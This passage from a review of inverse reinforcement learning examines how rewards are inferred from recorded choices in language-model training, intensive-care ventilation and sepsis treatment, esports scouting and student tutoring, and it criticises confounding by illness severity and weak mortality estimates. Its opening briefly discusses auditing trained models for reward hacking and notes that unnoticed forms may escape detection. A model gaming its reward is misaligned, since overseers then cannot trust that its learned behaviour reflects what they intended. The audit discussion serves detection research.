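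Those are strong results for known problems, but an audit that needs hacked examples may miss forms of hacking that nobody has noticed, because the examples won't include them. The score R also reflects every change during training, rewarded or not. Suppose the original model gives long answers 20% of the time and the trained one 60%. R will then be higher for long answers than for short ones by log 3 − log 0.5, or 1.79. The reward model may have rewarded length, or it may have rewarded accuracy and the longer answers happened to be more accurate. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and they aim to find one that explains the change rather than to recover the exact reward used in training.

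Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce this ambiguity. They compare responses from a model before and after training to avoid toxic language, and fit a reward that ranks the later response in each pair higher. Their method, Failure-Aware IRL, requires a larger margin between the two responses when the fitted reward ranks them wrongly or nearly ties them. The resulting reward matched the true one better than standard methods did, and training a new model on it reduced toxicity almost as much as training on the true reward. Patel and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs can also expose blind spots in the trained model, which would make the method useful for audits.

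They prove that the extra constraints always shrink the set of feasible rewards, but apart from exact ties, the constraints exclude only scaled-down versions of rewards that remain feasible. The reward is linear, θ·h, where h is a list of features of the response. An ordinary pair requires θ·d ≥ 0, where d is the difference between the features of its two responses, and a difficult pair requires θ·d ≥ M for some positive margin M. Any θ that ranks the difficult pairs correctly, by however little, meets the stricter condition when multiplied by a large enough number. In practice, a penalty on large values of θ can give the margin more effect, but this could also make the result worse. Training doesn't improve every response, and if the original response in a difficult pair was actually the less toxic one, the constraint excludes the true reward.

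## Studies of recorded human decisions

Hospitals, schools and sports clubs record people's decisions, but nobody can compare a reward inferred from these records with the true one, and few researchers can test the resulting policy on real people. Most instead test how well the reward predicts other recorded choices, or use the same records to estimate how well its policy would perform. Many of these studies use non-adversarial inverse methods, but they are still a useful comparison because their data have the same gaps.

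### Taking patients off a ventilator

Intensive-care doctors decide when a patient can breathe without a ventilator and how much sedative to give in the meantime. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) uses MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, to infer what doctors weigh in these decisions. The study covers 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol, spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and left the hospital alive. A state consists of 13 features, such as heart rate, oxygen level and age. An action consists of a ventilator setting (on or off) and one of four propofol levels. Each step lasts ten minutes.

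Yu and colleagues defined the seven parts of the reward in advance with the help of clinical guidelines, and the method learns only their weights. One part rewards normal vital signs, another penalises sudden changes in them, and others concern time on the ventilator and having to put a patient back on it. The method uses Bayesian inference instead of a classifier. It assumes that an action's probability is proportional to exp(αQ) and searches for weights that make the doctors' actions probable.

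A simpler method, which compares average features of whole trajectories, never converged. Yu and colleagues attribute this to features such as length of stay, which also depend on bed shortages and each doctor's preferences.

The table shows how often the policies matched the doctors' actions on 141 held-out admissions.

| Reward weights | Both actions | Ventilator | Sedative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
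| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Best of three random sets | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |

The largest learned weights were 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.26 for normal vital signs, while sudden changes got only 0.06. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to the first two. But equal weights of 0.14 matched almost as many actions, so the data give little reason to prefer the learned weights as an account of what doctors want. Yu and colleagues also describe time on the ventilator as a cost, but their printed formula adds it to the reward.

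The 99.7% match is also less impressive than it looks. The training admissions average about 500 steps. If a patient goes on and off the ventilator once, a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is will match the recorded decisions at more than 99% of steps.

The learned policy matched 44.5% of sedation actions for patients whom doctors weaned successfully at the first attempt, and 63.4% for patients who needed a breathing tube more than once. Yu and colleagues attribute the repeat intubations to wrong decisions. The recovered reward therefore fits the decisions they consider wrong better than the ones they consider expert.

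### Inferring a reward for sepsis treatment

Sepsis is an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) studied 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 14.5% died. They kept both survivors and non-survivors and divided each stay into one-hour steps. Each state has 30 features, and each action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

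Yu and Huang's reward is a weighted sum of changes in clinical indicators. Some indicators, such as blood pressure and SOFA (a score for organ failure), come from guidelines. They used a tree-based model to choose two more, blood oxygen and clotting time, because these best predicted death. They then learned the weights with a Bayesian method similar to the one in the ventilation study. They tried seven combinations of indicators, and the resulting policies had estimated mortality rates between 11.3% and 17.2%.

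To get these figures, they first estimated each policy's return from the log, then converted it to a mortality rate using a curve that relates Q-values to deaths among the recorded patients. This second step is hard to justify. Patients with high Q-values probably died less often partly because they were less ill, and a policy with a higher estimated return doesn't make its patients less ill on arrival.

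### Illness on arrival

Survival is a poor label for good treatment because the sickest patients get the most treatment. Suppose 1,000 mildly ill and 1,000 severely ill people arrive with sepsis. Doctors give an early vasopressor to 100 of the mild cases and 800 of the severe ones, and the drug helps both groups.

| Illness on arrival | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
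| Mild | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Severe | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All patients | 575 of 900 (64%) | 910 of 1,100 (83%) |

Overall, patients who got the drug survived less often, because most of them were severely ill. An ideal classifier that compares survivors with all patients, without data on how ill they were, would score giving the drug at −0.15 and withholding it at 0.11. A policy trained with these scores as rewards would learn to withhold a drug that saves lives.

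If the classifier is given each patient's severity, it ranks the drug first in both groups. But giving the drug to a severely ill patient still scores −0.21, while withholding it from a mildly ill one scores 0.19. As with short and long delivery routes, this gap disappears if the classifier compares survivors only with patients in the same severity group. The average survival rate is 90.5% for mild cases and 58% for severe ones. Giving the drug then scores 0.05 in mild cases and withholding it scores −0.01, while in severe cases the scores are 0.03 and −0.15.

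In Yu and Huang's sepsis data, the patients who died were on average almost seven years older than the survivors, so a positive set made up of survivors would overrepresent younger patients.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes CCHAL, a non-adversarial method that corrects for differences in how ill patients were. It compares high-risk patients who did well with high-risk patients who did badly, and handles low-risk patients separately. It also tries to give each decision a share of the credit for the outcome. CCHAL outperformed earlier methods on three clinical datasets and one from teaching, but grouping by risk can only correct for recorded differences in illness.

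### Grading decisions instead of outcomes

Earlier adversarial work on treatment counted every decision as good if the patient survived and bad if the patient died. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead grade decisions individually, arguing that patients can survive mistakes or die despite good care.

Their sepsis data cover 12,305 patients from MIMIC-IV, although the abstract gives 19,711 trajectories. States have 48 features, steps last four hours, and the 25 actions are again combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A second dataset covers 1,601 people with diabetes at a hospital in Singapore, and each visit is one step.

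They use two rules to grade sepsis decisions. The more careful one groups similar patient states and counts, for each decision, how many of three signs then get worse: SOFA, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. A decision is bad if its count is above its group's average. One worsening sign is enough in a group that averages 0.8, while it takes two in a sicker group that averages 1.6.

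This rule accounts for recorded severity much better than survival does. But unless all decisions in a group have the same count, some will be above average even if every doctor made the best possible choice. Those labels would reflect luck, as labels based on the final outcome can.

The adversarial stage trains a policy to imitate the remaining decisions. One discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the doctors', and another helps steer the policy away from the bad decisions. Perera and colleagues also clone the bad decisions to get a poor policy, which they mix with the good one to get a policy of intermediate quality.

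The final reward comes from ranking these three policies, not from either discriminator. The method applies each policy to the states in a recorded stay and fits r(s, a) so that better policies get higher total rewards. Because all three totals are computed over the same states, comparing them can't show how desirable a state is. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every action in one state would raise all three totals equally, but an agent that plans with this reward would then try to bring patients into that state.

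A policy trained on the reward had an estimated mortality of 11.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best competing method and 21.4% for the doctors. These off-policy estimates rest on little evidence, because the effective sample size was only 860 out of 37,915 recorded decisions. Perera and colleagues also derived mortality from its relation to expected return among recorded patients, so their estimate has the same weakness as Yu and Huang's.

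The paper reports two more checks. Mortality was generally lowest where doctors gave doses close to the policy's, and rose as the difference grew. But if the sickest patients in each severity group get the largest doses, a policy that recommends moderate doses will show some of this pattern even if the drugs have no effect. The learned reward was also higher on average for survivors. Its training didn't use deaths, but it did use labels based on organ failure, lactate and blood pressure, so a simple measure of illness would probably pass this test too.

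In the two sepsis studies, Smart Imitator recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave, while Yu and Huang's policies recommend about 35% less. Both studies use versions of the same database and predict fewer deaths. The studies differ in their patients, time steps and rewards, but their conflicting recommendations are a good reason not to treat either prediction as a medical finding.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a non-adversarial method to learn treatment objectives from preferences in clinical narratives. An advantage of comparing trajectories is that none of them has to be good. But if the narratives were written after the outcome was known, the preferences could still favour the trajectories of patients who were less ill.

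### Recognising how someone plays

Esports clubs often look for a player who resembles a particular star. *Scouting by Reward* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adversarially training a separate discriminator for each of five professionals in the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. States include a player's position, health and equipment, and actions include movement, aiming and firing. The system also receives a text description of each clip, which an AI model generates from the video.

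The dataset has only about 30 clips across the five players. Each discriminator's positive examples are one professional's own play, whether or not it led to a win. Its negative examples come from a policy that learns to imitate that professional, as in GAIL. A candidate's score is the average of −log(1 − D) over a clip.

On 50 unseen clips, the system identified the right professional 84% of the time, compared with 57% for four professional analysts and 20% for random guessing. The analysts were better at rating degrees of similarity, with a correlation of 0.52 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.45 for the system. The reference appears to be a consensus of human ratings, which may have favoured the analysts. All the test clips came from one map, and some weapon and glove designs remained visible, so the results may not apply to ordinary scouting.

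The scores don't measure what the professional values. As with GAIL, a perfect imitator would leave D at 0.5, so every step the professional takes would score 0.69. The scores are informative only because the imitation is imperfect, so they partly reflect that imitator's faults. Also, a habitual way of aiming could identify a player just as well as a tactical preference could.

Earlier sports studies inferred rewards for whole leagues or teams. Yan and colleagues describe how Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020) used millions of ice-hockey events to rank players under a single league-wide reward. Rahimian and Toka (2021) inferred attacking and defensive rewards for football teams from match records. A league-wide reward makes players comparable, but it can't show differences in what individual players want.

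### Students with different goals

Some students want to learn as much as possible, while others want to finish quickly, so a single reward fitted to both groups may describe neither. Islam studied this with an online probability tutor that let students choose whether to solve each problem alone, work on it with the tutor or read a worked solution. The state had 142 features, such as the time per step and the share of correct answers.

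Islam selected 53 of 128 students as experts because they either moved up a performance group between the first and last tests or stayed in the top group. This has the same weakness as selecting patients by survival. Twenty-two of the experts were already in the top group at the start, so their results are weak evidence of whether they made good choices.

Islam's method, EM-EDM, sorts the students into groups while fitting a policy for each group. It alternates between two steps:

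1. Estimate how likely each student is to belong to each group, from how well the group's policy predicts that student's choices.
2. Refit each group's policy, giving more weight to the students who probably belong to it.

Suppose a student's three choices have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 under one group's policy and 0.3 each under the other's. The products are 0.12 and 0.027. If the groups are equally large, the probability that the student belongs to the first is 82%.

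The policies come from energy-based distribution matching (EDM), a non-adversarial method that makes the recorded actions probable while also matching how often each state occurs, without running the policy. The table shows how often each method predicted a held-out student's choice. The last column gives results for training on one semester and testing on a later one.

| Method | Adversarial | Both semesters mixed | Later semester |
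|---|---|---|---|
| EM-EDM, several groups | No | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| EDM, one group | No | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| GAIL | Yes | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| AIRL | Yes | 36.5% | 34.1% |
| Behaviour cloning | No | 35.4% | 32.8% |

With three options, AIRL did little better than guessing. But this is weak evidence against adversarial methods in general. Islam describes AIRL in its usual online form and doesn't explain how the discriminator got its negative examples from a fixed log. Behaviour cloning also did surprisingly badly, given that EDM's loss is the cloning loss plus a term for the states. The baselines may therefore have been poorly tuned.

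The advantage of EM-EDM over EDM depends on how the method assigned test students to groups. If it used their recorded choices, as it does in training, its predictions were based partly on the answers it was supposed to predict.

Goals can also change within a single trajectory. The THEMES method, which Islam applies to the same tutor, divides each trajectory into phases and fits policies to them. With 89 selected students from four semesters, it predicted 76.3% of choices in later semesters, against 70.5% for EM-EDM. One student stayed in the same phase throughout, while another passed through four. THEMES also predicted treatment better than EM-EDM in three sets of hospital records.

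Islam interprets the groups and phases as having different reward functions. That may be right, but students with the same goal and different abilities would also make different choices. EDM produces policies rather than explicit rewards, so turning a group's policy into a reward would require a further assumption, such as a known reward for an anchor action.

### Information missing from the record

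Doctors respond to signs that nobody records. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation. Doctors give a vasopressor to 90% of the patients with mottled skin and to 10% of the others. The drug then appears in 50% of the records, and a soft-optimal model fitted to them assigns equal Q-values to giving and withholding it, as if doctors were indifferent. In fact, the Q-value of giving the drug is 2.2 higher than that of withholding it for patients with mottled skin, and 2.2 lower for the others.

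The private shocks in economists' models are usually independent from one step to the next, so they don't capture an unrecorded sign such as mottled skin, which may last for hours. Mottled skin may also predict death, so a drug given in response to it can look harmful even among patients with the same recorded severity. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work suggesting that a state should include the latest treatment and outcome, along with simple summaries of earlier history. These additions help when the missing information is earlier in the record, but not when nobody recorded it.

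The length of a time step causes other errors. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 for two hours, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next two hours. If the time step is four hours, the data show an average pressure of 65 and a dose of the drug. The doctor never saw a pressure of 65, and the average already includes the drug's effect.

Shorter steps don't necessarily fix this, because hospitals take some measurements only every few hours. Yu and colleagues filled in the ten-minute steps of the ventilation study by fitting a curve to each patient's measurements. The value at 10:10 can therefore depend on a blood test from noon, which the doctor had not yet seen. Perera and colleagues instead carry the last known value forward, which avoids using later measurements but may leave the state out of date.

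### What the choices can establish

Even imperfect records can show what people usually do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* estimates only the probability of each treatment in each state, without inferring a reward. The same approach can show that two doctors treat similar patients differently, provided the record includes whatever made the patients different.

An inferred reward can also be useful without being anyone's aim. For example, a navigation service can benefit from predicting that drivers avoid a road without knowing why. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, which they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. It has 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

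Testing whether people would do better by following a learned policy requires an experiment, and Islam ran one with 104 students on a probability course. The students chose how to work on each problem, but the tutor overrode choices that didn't match those of a policy based on EDM, which was trained on the choices of 244 earlier students. The students scored higher on the final test than a comparison group whose tutor didn't adapt to them. After adjustment for first-test scores, they also outscored students whose tutor used an offline reinforcement learning policy trained on data from 2,716 students.

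The EDM group spent longer with the tutor than the reinforcement learning group, so extra practice may explain part of that difference. The experiment is still much stronger evidence of benefit than the mortality estimates, because real students used the policy and took a test afterwards. But it didn't test any inferred reward, so the earlier students' aims remain unknown.
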